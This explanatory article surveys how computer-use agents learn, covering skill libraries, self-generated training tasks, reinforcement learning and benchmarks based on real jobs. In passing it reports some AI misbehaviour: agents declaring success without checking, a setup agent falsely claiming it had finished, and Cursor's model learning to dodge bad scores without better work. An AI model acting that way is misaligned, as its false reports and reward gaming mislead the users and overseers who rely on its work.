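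Much of what computer-use agents learn is visual, which raises the further problem of how to store it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning*, a survey of agent memory by Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2026), describes a trade-off between screenshots and written descriptions. A screenshot preserves more detail but takes more resources to store and retrieve. A written description is compact and easy to edit, but it may leave out a detail that nobody expected to matter. For example, the instruction "click the arrow icon" is ambiguous if a new screen has two arrow icons.

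### A playbook with separate entries

ACE avoids rewriting everything by dividing its advice into numbered entries. Each entry has counters for how often it helped and how often it misled the agent. Zhang and colleagues divide the work among three roles, which the same model can fill:

1. The Generator attempts the task and marks which entries were useful or misleading.
2. The Reflector studies the attempt and works out what went right or wrong.
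3. The Curator turns those lessons into a few small edits, which ordinary code merges into the playbook.

In October, the Generator follows entry 14, "find purchase order numbers under Open orders", and fails. It finds the numbers elsewhere and marks the entry as misleading. The Reflector infers that the menu is now called Commitments, and the Curator adds an entry for it. The advice about dollar invoices doesn't change.

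Entry 14 is still a problem, though. It may have helped 400 times and misled the agent only once, so its counters would still rate it highly on the day it becomes false. ACE also removes near-duplicates by comparing the meanings of entries. The entries for Open orders and Commitments are so similar that a careless clean-up could delete the correct one.

ACE can learn without being given correct answers. Zhang and colleagues report that it improved accuracy on AppWorld by up to 17.1% using only the results of running the agent's actions, and that it adapted much faster and more cheaply than other methods of revising a context. But in Asawa and colleagues' tests, ACE cost over three times as much as keeping the full history, and it carried almost nothing over when a task changed to a new variant. The two cost findings are compatible because they compare ACE with different alternatives. *DeepEdu-F*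 (2026), a framework for educational agents, notes that success depends on how the system produces its edits and which entries it shows the model as the playbook grows.

### Turning a successful run into a skill

Unlike a note, which can record a single fact, a skill contains a whole procedure. *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes skills as structured documents that specify when to use them, which steps to follow and what the agent needs to know. Several agent products, including Claude, Codex and OpenClaw, have adopted a common format for skills.

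To create a skill, the harness can give the model the trajectory from an invoice it processed successfully and ask for a reusable version. The model removes the wrong turns and replaces the supplier's name and the amounts with blanks. It might also add a check, such as reopening the saved invoice and comparing its total with the PDF. The harness saves the result with a title and a short description of when it applies. When another invoice arrives, the model typically reads the titles and descriptions, selects the skill for supplier invoices, and receives the full instructions.

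Some skills also contain scripts that the harness can run. A script that looks for a menu named Open orders will stop with an error after the October update, while a model following written instructions can look at the screen and guess that Commitments is the replacement. Either way, the agent has to correct the stored skill, or it will have the same problem the next day.

### What ready-made skills are worth

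In *MacAgentBench*, Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications. They wrote or adapted 169 tasks and made four variants of each, with different details and wording. Almost 60% of the tasks involve both the graphical interface and typed commands.

The comparison covered three set-ups. The plain agent has only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. AgentS3 divides the work among several roles and can run code, but has no skill library. OpenClaw can also run code, and its official download includes ready-made skills for jobs such as managing reminders or email. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, the plain agent solved 39.2% of the tasks, AgentS3 66.9% and OpenClaw 73.7%.

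Fu and colleagues then split the tasks into those the ready-made skills covered and those they did not, leaving out unclear cases. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Model | OpenClaw | AgentS3 | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.4 | 84.3 | 55.9 |
| Covered | GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 72.6 | 67.6 |
| Covered | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 70.2 | 50.5 |
| Not covered | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.6 | 48.8 | 16.2 |
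| Not covered | GPT-5.4 | 33.8 | 41.9 | 45.6 |
| Not covered | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.1 | 37.5 | 13.8 |

On tasks without a skill, OpenClaw did worse than the plain agent with five of the eight models tested. Two of those five could not produce the format OpenClaw requires and scored zero on everything, two were behind by less than three points, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, lost by a wide margin. Claude and Gemini still did far better with OpenClaw than without it. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* therefore overstates the result when it concludes that OpenClaw "lost its edge completely" on these tasks.

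The uncovered tasks also seem harder in themselves. The plain agent had no skills, yet with Claude it succeeded on 55.9% of the covered tasks and 16.2% of the others. AgentS3 is a fairer comparison because it can also run code. With Claude, OpenClaw scored about five points higher than AgentS3 on tasks with skills available and three points lower on the rest. This suggests that the skills added roughly eight points, although the two systems differ in other ways.

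People wrote these recipes in advance, according to Help Net Security. The benchmark also deletes each virtual machine after its task, so an agent couldn't have carried a new skill to the next task. The result therefore shows that stored skills can be valuable, but not that agents can write them.

### Skills that agents write

Zhong and colleagues tested that directly. Their benchmark has 20 tasks, such as writing offer letters and filling in court forms, with 100 instances in all. A model writes skills for a task after seeing one instance, and a fixed agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then tries all the instances with those skills. The agent works with tools in a sandbox, so the benchmark doesn't test clicking through applications.

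The agent solved 10.17% of the instances without skills and 74.50% with skills written by people. Six models also wrote skills using each of four methods, and the average success rates for the methods ranged from 27% to 31%. The best combination of model and method reached 38.83%. These skills clearly helped, but the comparison favours the human-written ones because Zhong and colleagues selected tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill and that a model could solve at least once with the human-written skill.

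Learning from doing the task added surprisingly little. When the model wrote a skill in a single pass, the average was 30.44%. When it also tried the skill, reviewed its own attempt and revised the text, the average was 31.08%, less than one percentage point higher.

Zhong and colleagues also ran four rounds of revision on the office tasks. When the model reviewed its own work, accuracy rose briefly and then fell sharply. When it could question a teacher that had access to the human-written skills, accuracy kept rising. Outside feedback doesn't always help, though. In the main comparison, the method with the teacher averaged only 27.47%. Still, the invoice agent is more likely to improve its skill if the accountant tells it what went wrong than if it keeps editing alone.

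The effect of skills also depended on the kind of work. On the office tasks, average success rose from zero without skills to between 31% and 54%, depending on the method. On two utility tasks, organising messy files and running a temperature simulation, every method lowered the average. Invoice entry is more like the office tasks, since it follows much the same procedure each time.

On the office tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote better skills from one example than from three or five. It wrote each skill in a single pass, and success was 56.67% with one example, 23.33% with three and 27.78% with five. Zhong and colleagues think the extra examples led it to write broader instructions with less useful detail. An agent that tries to write a single skill to cover every supplier could make the same mistake.

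Their benchmark tests each skill on other instances of the task it came from. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) instead lets a skill library grow over five streams of 100 subtasks each. The agent can create or modify skills after feedback, and the benchmark compares its results with results from doing the subtasks independently.

### Showing the agent how

The accountant may find it easier to demonstrate a procedure than to describe it. *UI-Mate* presents a way to turn a recording of a person or another agent into a workflow. A program divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a test for completion and written descriptions of the actions, including what the relevant buttons look like. The descriptions contain no screen coordinates, so the agent can't replay the clicks.

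During a task, the model sees the list of subtasks and the detailed steps for the current one. When the screen meets the completion test, the model issues a special action that moves it to the next subtask. The current screenshot takes priority over the recording. If the accountant made her recording in September, it will show Open orders, but the agent can use Commitments in October and still complete the subtask, because the completion test checks whether the right purchase order number is on the form.

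The UI-Mate team at Tencent also built OSWorkerBench, a set of 100 long office tasks across 41 applications. Of these, 67 require the agent to remember changing information for later use, and 49 require it to move information among at least three applications. UI-Mate-27B completed 41.0% of the tasks without demonstrations.

The team gave the agent one demonstration for each of 33 tasks. The rate of complete success rose from 17.2% to 35.4%, and the average share of the work that the agent finished rose from 67.9% to 81.1%. Even with a worked solution, the agent failed to finish almost two-thirds of the tasks. Each demonstration was a successful run of the same task by a strong agent, so the experiment shows that a stored procedure can make an agent more reliable, but not that the agent can apply it to a different task. To test this, the benchmark includes human recordings of related tasks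 for 45 of its target tasks.

### When stored lessons stop helping

A renamed menu is a fairly easy change to learn from, because the old instruction visibly fails. Asawa and colleagues' database task includes a less obvious change. Halfway through, a migration adds updated prices for some products but keeps the old price column. An agent relying on its earlier notes can still run its query and get a plausible answer based on outdated prices, with no error message. The invoice agent would face the same problem if Open orders remained in the menu but stopped receiving new orders. Recording when and where the agent learned something would help the firm find notes that may be out of date, but a person or the agent would still have to check them.

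An agent can also apply a correct lesson where it doesn't hold. If one subsidiary hasn't installed the October update, "use Commitments" is wrong there. *RIZZ* (2026) addresses this by keeping both shared playbooks and separate ones for different branches of work. It sends each task to a suitable playbook and requires evidence from several branches before making a rule general. The invoice agent could then learn the new menu name for headquarters without applying it to the subsidiary, provided the harness recognised which firm each invoice belonged to.

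An agent may also have the right skill and never open it. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the agent used between 60% and 84% of the skills available to it, depending on the method the model had used to write them. The method with the highest use had the lowest average success, so getting an agent to open more skills would not be enough.

As lessons accumulate, the harness has to show the model more of them or choose among them. Showing more makes each request longer and can make the useful advice harder for the model to find. Choosing adds a risk of leaving that advice out, and deleting old entries can remove a rule that the firm needs only at the end of the tax year. The firm can keep maintaining the stored lessons, or try to train the most useful ones into the model's weights.

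## Learning by retraining the model on its own work

For the invoice agent to know about the Commitments menu without reading a note, the firm has to change the model's weights. To do that, the firm needs tasks for the agent to practise on, a way to tell which attempts succeeded, and some assurance that the training won't make the agent worse at what it could already do.

Office software makes this difficult. Researchers can write a maths problem from scratch and check the result against an answer key, but a practice task for an accounting package has to fit the existing menus and records. The last screenshot also may not show whether the agent did the task properly, because the agent could have changed another invoice by mistake before saving the right one.

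Xue and colleagues built ACuRL (Autonomous Curriculum Reinforcement Learning), a training procedure that needs no tasks or demonstrations from people. The agent practises on isolated copies of the software, so its mistakes don't affect anyone's real work.

### Finding tasks that fit the software

The agent first explores the application without a goal, trying menus and functions while the system records its actions and screenshots. In the accounting package, it might come across the Commitments menu at this stage without finding out what people use it for.

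Next, the agent reviews real documents. Xue and colleagues collected slides, spreadsheets, emails and other files from the web, and told the agent to look through them in each application without changing anything. KAlgebra, a mathematics program, has no obvious documents to collect, so they relied on exploration alone for it.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then uses the recordings to write 256 tasks per application for each round of training. It is told to write goals that a real user might have and that are precise enough to check, without step-by-step directions. Human reviewers judged 94% of a sample of 144 tasks valid. Most of the eight invalid tasks were ambiguous, left out information or required a function the software didn't have.

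The tasks get harder from round to round. In the presentation program Impress, for example, one first-round task was to rename a slide, while a third-round task was to draw a connector from the top of a pyramid to a particular piece of text.

### Adjusting the difficulty

At the end of a round, the agent attempts each task m times, and the system calculates its success rate:

pₖ = (1/m) Σⱼ yₖⱼ

Here k is the task, j is the attempt, and yₖⱼ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The success rate is therefore the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Xue and colleagues used eight attempts. GPT-5 receives the rates and follows a different rule for each level of difficulty:

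- **Easy (above 70%, or at least six successes):** write a more demanding task, for example with more steps or extra conditions.
- **Medium (30% to 70%, or three to five successes):** write a task that needs similar skills in a different situation.
- **Hard (below 30%, or at most two successes):** write a simpler task that practises one of the skills the agent lacks.

If the invoice agent can enter an ordinary invoice seven times out of eight, its next task might be to split one between two departments. If it almost always fails at that, it might practise assigning a single line to a department. Before the first round, GPT-5 writes a set of basic tasks used only to measure the agent's starting ability.

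With the adjustment, one agent's success rate in Impress rose from 31.1% to 40.7% over three rounds, compared with 36.4% when GPT-5 wrote new tasks without being given the results. When the agent kept practising the first round's tasks, its success rate reached 34.2% and then fell to 32.6%, which Xue and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning the agent adapted too closely to those tasks.

### Deciding whether an attempt worked

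A second automatic system, CUAJudge, grades the attempts. For an invoice task, it would first list the requirements, such as the right supplier, amount and purchase order number. It would then select the relevant screenshots and compare the application's state before and after the attempt. It can pass an attempt only if it finds evidence for every requirement, and it must fail any attempt that made unrelated changes.

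CUAJudge agreed with people on 93.7% of 288 attempts taken from the training runs. People rejected about one in 18 of the attempts it passed. Xue and colleagues also compared it with OSWorld's checking programs on 1,444 attempts by four other agents, and the two agreed on 87.5%.

Despite that average, CUAJudge's passes can be unreliable when an agent rarely succeeds. Only 42.1% of the attempts by OpenAI's o3 model that CUAJudge passed had also satisfied OSWorld's checkers. The figures imply that o3 succeeded about one time in eleven, so even a small number of wrong passes outnumbered the right ones. An agent starting on unfamiliar software could succeed just as rarely, and training would then reinforce many failed attempts. ACuRL reduces this risk by giving a weak agent easier tasks.

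*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues) uses programs rather than a model to judge the results. It generates each task together with its software environment and a program that checks whether the task was completed, and has produced 32,122 such sets across 110 environments. For a closed accounting package, though, the checking program would still need access to the package's records.

### Eight attempts at one invoice

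Suppose the agent has to enter an invoice using the new Commitments menu. It makes eight attempts on separate copies of the package, and CUAJudge passes three of them. Those three each receive a reward of 1, and the other five receive 0.

ACuRL learns from these rewards through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task with one another. It gives attempt i an advantage Aᵢ:

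Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R₈)) / std(R₁, …, R₈)

R is the reward, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. With three successes, the mean is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each successful attempt therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each failed one has (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

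Every action in an attempt receives the same advantage. If a successful attempt included a wrong click that the agent later corrected, training encourages that click too. If a failed attempt opened the Commitments menu correctly but went wrong later, training still discourages opening the menu. The method relies on many attempts to correct these errors, since opening Commitments should appear more often in successful attempts than in failed ones.

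If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage rises to about 2.65 and the seven failures get −0.38 each. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, and the formula would divide zero by zero. *OR Else* (2026) avoids this by setting a small minimum for the denominator. Every advantage is then zero, so the agent learns nothing from the comparison.

This is why ACuRL is designed to keep tasks at medium difficulty. When a fraction p of the attempts succeeds, the average absolute value of the advantages is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 0.66 when one attempt in eight succeeds, 0.97 when three do, and 1, the maximum, when four do.

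The update also limits how strongly one training step can push the probability of any action. Each step uses 16 tasks with eight attempts each, and a full run has three rounds of 75 steps, or 28,800 attempts per application. At 200 invoices a day, the invoice agent would need 144 working days to enter 28,800 invoices. Xue and colleagues spent about $30 per application on writing tasks and $108 on judging attempts. They also needed eight Nvidia H100 chips and a server that could run 128 copies of the software at once.

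### Results in six applications

Xue and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, the two small models they had used to study software changes. They trained a separate copy of each model on each application, and each row of the table gives the results for one application. The figures are success rates in per cent, averaged over three test runs.

| Application | Test tasks | UI-TARS before | UI-TARS after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
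|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress (presentations) | 107 | 31.1 | 40.7 | 27.0 | 39.2 |
| Calc (spreadsheets) | 107 | 6.5 | 9.0 | 15.3 | 24.2 |
| Writer (documents) | 83 | 15.7 | 22.5 | 18.9 | 30.1 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 35.5 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 80.0 |
| KAlgebra (mathematics) | 31 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 9.7 | 26.9 |
| Celestia (astronomy) | 33 | 17.2 | 24.2 | 10.1 | 18.2 |

Every copy improved, by 2.5 to 28.9 percentage points. The largest gain was in Thunderbird, about four more tasks out of 15. The gains in KAlgebra were more impressive because both models started near 10% and more than doubled their success rates. Retraining had also helped these models after software changes.

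Most of the agents still failed more often than they succeeded. Xue and colleagues examined the failures of their best agent, which they had trained across five applications, and attributed 37% to poor planning or not knowing the software well enough. In another 30.4%, the agent declared success without checking the result. An invoice agent that did this could leave an invoice unsaved and move on to the next.

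### What happened to older abilities

Xue and colleagues also tested each copy on the five applications other than the one it had just practised. Across 60 comparisons with the original models, the success rate rose in 46, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 4.1 points, or one or two tasks out of 33, in Celestia after training on Calc. Xue and colleagues suggest that the agents learned habits useful in many programs, such as avoiding redundant actions.

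These results are good evidence that training on one application need not cause a large loss elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about training on one application after another. In a separate experiment, UI-TARS practised in Impress first, then KAlgebra, then Calc. Its success rate in Impress rose from 31.1% to 40.7% after the first stage, then fell to 36.7% after the second and 33.9% after the third, losing 6.8 of the 9.6 points it had gained. In Calc, the last application, it scored 6.6%, almost the same as before any training.

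Xue and colleagues emphasise that this agent had the highest average across all six applications, 24.7%, and that it remained above its original score in Impress. The later stages were also shorter than the first. But the agent had lost most of its improvement in Impress, which would matter to a firm that had paid to retrain it for presentations.

The range of tests is also narrow. Three of the six applications belong to the same office suite, and Thunderbird's 15 tasks could easily miss the loss of a skill that users seldom need. The tests don't cover abilities outside these applications, such as following an accountant's instructions in another language. If a firm retrained the model every month, small losses could add up.

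To explain why the agents forgot so little, Xue and colleagues looked at how much their weights had changed. Only about 20% had changed by more than 0.00001. Leaving most weights almost untouched may well help, but in a model with roughly seven billion weights, 20% is about 1.4 billion, and old abilities may depend on those. Agents trained on different applications also had a 35–45% overlap in which weights changed substantially. Xue and colleagues think this partly explains why practice in one program helps in another, but the overlap also means that later training could undo earlier lessons.

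### Remedies for forgetting

The simplest remedy is replay, in which the firm would mix some of the spring's dollar invoices into August's domestic ones. This requires storing old data, which may be confidential or out of date. For example, replaying a successful invoice from September would teach the agent to look for Open orders again.

Another approach penalises changes to important weights. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed a version called elastic weight consolidation, which trains the model to minimise:

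L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new measures errors on the new tasks. θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depended on that weight. The penalty grows with the square of the weight's change, and λ sets the penalty's overall strength. A large λ protects the agent's performance on dollar invoices but may stop it from learning the new form. Other methods reserve different weights for different tasks.

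ACuRL uses none of these methods, and even removes a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The agent learns from its own latest attempts at tasks it can sometimes do. Chen, Razin and colleagues argued in 2025 that learning from a model's own attempts reduces forgetting. This is plausible because the successful actions are ones the model was already fairly likely to take, so training may have to change it less than copying somebody else's demonstration would. Xue and colleagues didn't compare the two kinds of training, so their experiments can't show whether learning from its own attempts reduced the agent's forgetting.

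The earlier *SEAgent* (2025) also explored unfamiliar software and generated its own tasks, from simple to complex. A separate model assessed each step of an attempt, so training could discourage a particular wrong action instead of treating every step alike. SEAgent also avoided learning programs in sequence by training specialists for individual applications and then using them to produce one general agent. In a newsletter post about the paper, vladbogo reports a 34.5% success rate for the general agent, compared with 32.2% for the specialists and 30.6% for an agent trained on all the applications together.

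In Xue and colleagues' comparison, ACuRL scored higher than SEAgent in Impress and Celestia, the same in Writer and one point lower in KAlgebra. ACuRL used 225 reinforcement-learning steps, while SEAgent first learned from examples and then used about 1,000.

### Skills during the day, retraining at night

The invoice agent can't wait for thousands of practice attempts before it learns about Commitments. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by combining a skill library with slower changes to the weights. When the agent fails, a language model studies the failures and writes new skills, which take effect immediately. Attempts made with the new skills then supply the data for retraining. The system trains during the user's sleeping hours, after 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or while the calendar shows a meeting.

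Combining skill updates with retraining creates a problem with old data. Suppose an attempt fails because the agent followed a skill's instruction to open "Open orders", and the harness then corrects the skill. If that attempt goes into the next training run, the model is penalised for a mistake that the new skill has already fixed. MetaClaw labels every attempt with the version of the skill library the agent was using and discards attempts from before the latest change.

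MetaClaw also changes the model in a more limited way than ACuRL. It uses LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. A firm can remove the added weights if they make the agent worse, but they can still interfere with old abilities while they are in use.

To test the system, Xia and colleagues wrote 934 questions spread over 44 simulated workdays. The first part has 346 questions over 30 days and gets harder as it goes on. The second has 588 questions over 14 days. Some questions are multiple-choice and ask about procedures. In the others, the agent edits or creates files with typed commands, and a program checks the result. The agent never has to click through screens, so the benchmark covers only part of what a computer-use agent does.

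The table shows two percentages: average accuracy over all questions and the share of file tasks that passed every check. Kimi-K2.5 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

| | 30 days: accuracy | 30 days: files passed | 14 days: accuracy | 14 days: files passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 2.0 | 21.1 | 18.2 |
| With skills | 28.3 | 2.0 | 26.9 | 33.8 |
| With skills and retraining | 40.6 | 16.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 |
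| GPT-5.2 | 41.1 | 14.7 | 44.9 | 58.4 |
| With skills | 44.0 | 17.1 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

In the first part, skills made Kimi more accurate but did not help it complete more file tasks, while retraining did. One task was to add an entry with four fields to a log. The skills reminded Kimi how to write the date and time, but it still left out the list of changes. After retraining, it filled in all four fields. The invoice agent might have a similar problem if it could recite the rule about purchase order numbers but often forgot to apply it during a long batch.

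In the 14-day part, the retrained agent passed about one of each day's 11 file tasks during the first four days, and all 11 on days 12 and 14. In the 30-day part, however, all the agents did poorly on the last days, which were the hardest. Retraining also made Kimi slightly worse at multiple-choice questions in that part, as its behaviour shifted towards working on files. ACuRL mostly avoided this kind of trade-off.

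Xia and colleagues did not test retraining without skills, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on using both together. They also warn that the gains may differ in size on real work, because they wrote the workdays themselves.

### A coding agent that learns from its customers

At least one company already retrains a commercial agent on data from its use. Cursor, which makes programming software, does this with its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that can produce a new version as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science, a teaching site, dates the account to March 2026.

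In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and turns users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version, and releases it only if the tests show no significant loss of ability. This guards against forgetting more directly than relying on the training method to prevent it.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users and reports that 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in the users' code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself. It also had to change its rewards after the model learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. Even so, Composer is an exception to Patel's complaint that labs learn almost nothing from the work their models do for users.

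A single firm would struggle to copy this method. Jackson and colleagues say the signal from users is noisy and training needs large batches to make progress. If the invoice agent read three million tokens of screenshots a day, it would need about 333 working days to collect one billion. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would have to learn from much less data than the shared model does.

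## How benchmarks are built from real jobs

Cursor can test a new version of its agent with its existing users. Researchers comparing agents from several developers need tasks that every agent can attempt under the same conditions, without touching anyone's real accounts. They build benchmarks to provide these tasks, and increasingly base them on paid work.

### Four meanings of "a real job"

A benchmark of invoice entry could have a basis in a real job in four ways:

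- Its designers chose bookkeeping from official statistics, which show how many people do the work and what they earn.
- An accountant wrote the tasks, perhaps from a batch of invoices she once had to process herself.
- The files and software are authentic, so the agent gets crooked scans from actual suppliers and the package that firms really use.
- An accountant would accept any result that passes.

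A benchmark can have tasks written by practitioners without covering many occupations. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), 256 experts with a median of 11 years' experience created and reviewed the tasks, but they came from a narrow range of occupations. They included former management consultants, investment bankers and corporate lawyers. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) used US economic data to choose software for every major group of occupations, but AI models wrote the tasks.

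Acceptance by the profession is the least often tested of the four. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* that existing tests measure whether an agent can operate professional software, but almost none check whether the profession would accept the result. An agent might enter every figure from an invoice in the right field but record the invoice in the wrong financial year.

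### The O*NET database

Designers who want to choose occupations systematically often start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes about a thousand occupations and the tasks, skills and knowledge each involves. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) counts 18,797 task statements in one recent edition. Most have an importance score from one to five, averaged over survey responses.

O*NET also groups similar tasks from different occupations into increasingly broad activities. In an example from *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), compiling financial data for quarterly budget reports falls under preparing financial documents, which falls under documenting and recording information. Because O*NET uses the same occupation codes as the government's employment and wage figures, researchers can estimate how many people do a kind of work and how much they earn from it.

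A task statement is only a sentence, so whoever builds the benchmark has to supply the invoices, the accounting package and a description of a good result.

### What 43 benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used O*NET to work out which jobs agent benchmarks test. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. In each benchmark, an agent acts in an environment and at least some tasks resemble work.

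The researchers built one classification of occupations, with 23 job families at the top level, and another of 41 skills. They gave GPT-5 the instructions for each task and asked it to pick every matching entry. To save money, they sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until new batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. Two people checked the matches for 90 tasks, and agreement was about 90%.

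Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the occupational classification and 85.4% of the skills. These percentages correspond to 13 of the 23 job families and 35 of the 41 skills, so a single matching task was apparently enough for a whole family to count as covered. Even by this generous measure, no single benchmark covered half of the families. GDPval, a set of projects written by industry experts, covered the most at 47.8%, while the original OSWorld covered 30.4%.

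The number of tasks in each family is more lopsided. According to a news summary of the study *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, there are 8,622 examples for computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 5.2 million Americans, and 3,186 for office and administrative support, which employs 18.2 million, including the clerks who enter invoices. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, but these fields account for 1.4% and 0.3% of the examples. The benchmarks also rarely test dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

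The emphasis on programming is easier to defend, despite the employment figures, because an agent that writes good code can use that skill in many other jobs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think convenience explains much of the imbalance, since programming tasks are easy to state and their answers are easy to check automatically. They also warn that a task can be relevant to a job without representing it well. Copying one total into a spreadsheet might match an accounting task in O*NET but would leave out most of what makes accounting difficult.

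### OSWorld 2.0

The 108 workflows in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld.

In one workflow, the agent submits an expense claim. It has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amounts among several receipts, match them to bank records and get an employee's details from an earlier report. While it is working, an email arrives that changes the claim. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent should ask a simulated user, a language model that answers only from facts the designers gave it.

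Firms seldom publish such workflows, partly because they contain sensitive data. The developers got good tasks by interviewing practitioners, but interviews were too expensive to conduct on a large scale. Questionnaires yielded few usable tasks, and language models generated shallow workflows with unrealistic files. A small group of trained annotators therefore wrote about 90% of the tasks. They learned each field from video tutorials, official documentation and practice with the software, and took task ideas from online discussions and their own work.

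The annotators used or adapted real documents where possible. They also built their own versions of 31 websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat, so that the pages would stay the same between tests. Two people then completed each task by hand, and several agents attempted it to expose mistakes in the scoring. For example, if the task was to find the shortest walking route, a checker that tested only the stops along the way might accept a driving route.

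Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints, weighted by importance and difficulty. The partial score gives credit for every checkpoint that passes. The binary score, which Epoch AI uses in its chart of results, counts a task only if all its checkpoints pass.

The best agent in the original experiments, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Since a completed task has a partial score of 100%, its average on the tasks it failed must have been about 43%. It had often done much of the work on those tasks, but a partly completed expense claim is of little use to a finance department. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did worse on longer tasks, completing between 20% and 24% of those under 45 minutes and none of those over 163 minutes.

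Claude Fable 5.1 soon surpassed these results. It had just raised full completion above 45% and the partial score above 60% when Mengqi Yuan, one of the developers, gave a talk on *OSWorld 2.0* in September 2026. These scores may understate the model's ability, because its safeguards intervened on some tasks and it scored zero on them.

Scores from different set-ups aren't directly comparable. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a separate tool for shell commands and used the same Qwen model as the agent, the judge and the simulated user. The original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge and the simulated user for every agent.

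The benchmark's developers estimated its coverage of occupations by matching the tasks to groups of occupations. Document preparation has the largest share of the estimated economic value, at 23.8%, while finance and operations analysis has 16.3%. Yuan said in her talk that the benchmark doesn't include the specialist software used in medicine, law and finance.

### Gym-Anything and CUA-World

Aggarwal and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon began with the software. To decide which programs mattered most, they estimated the economic value of the work done in each:

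value of a program = Σ (G × p × c × s)

The sum runs over occupations. G is the part of US GDP attributed to an occupation, based on its employment and wages, and p is the fraction of its work that involves computers. c is the share of that computer work done with a category of software, such as accounting packages, and s is the program's share of that category.

Suppose an occupation accounts for $50 billion of GDP, does 80% of its work on computers, and does half of that computer work in accounting packages. A package with a tenth of that market would be attributed 50 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 = $2 billion from this occupation. G and p come from official data and occupational surveys, but a language model with web search estimated c and s, so the GDP-based ranking rests only partly on official data.

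This produced a catalogue of about 16,600 programs. Only about 3,400 had a graphical interface and could run for free without an online account or special hardware. If an important program didn't meet these conditions, Aggarwal and colleagues replaced it with the closest usable one from its category. The commercial package that holds a firm's invoices could therefore be replaced by a free alternative that works quite differently. They then chose 200 programs to balance economic value with coverage of all 22 major civilian occupation groups.

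In the next stage, one agent installed each program, filled it with realistic data and took screenshots to show that the program worked. This agent often claimed to have finished when the program was still showing its setup screen or contained placeholder data, so a second agent checked the evidence and sent back a list of faults. The first agent also recorded solutions in a shared memory. For example, it noted that one web platform's services had to be ready before the interface could open, and later builds of similar platforms used that lesson from the start.

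Claude tried out each program and proposed five tasks for it. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote 75 more from those examples without using the software. Automatic filters removed near-duplicates and tasks whose opening screen didn't match the instructions. The remaining 12,103 tasks make up the CUA-World collection.

A vision-language model grades each attempt using a weighted checklist and answers that the agent can't see. In one task, the agent has to add up an operator's flight time for October 2023. The setup data contain two matching flights, of 45 and 90 minutes, along with flights by other operators or from other months. The grader is given the correct total, 135 minutes. It also gives a score of zero if the agent bypassed the software, for instance by editing its data files.

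CUA-World-Long is a harder set of 200 tasks, one for each program. An agent analyzed where a strong computer-use agent had failed on existing tasks and designed new ones around those weaknesses. People then checked all 200. The best model passed 27.5%. Because the tasks target known weaknesses, this figure is a poor estimate of how much ordinary professional work the model could do, but it is more useful for comparing agents. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, improved from 11.5% to 14.0% when another model reviewed its supposedly finished work and gave it feedback on what was missing.

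### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) combined official statistics with work from practitioners. A language model screened O*NET's 1,016 occupations for computer-based work, leaving 117 occupation codes. The researchers grouped these into 51 subfields by the kind of work they produce, then added four for recent kinds of digital work that the official classification leaves out, for a total of 55.

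More than 250 experts helped build the benchmark, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. Reviewers accepted each project or returned it for revision. Engineers turned the accepted projects into tasks that an agent could run, and other experts checked the reference answers and the scoring.

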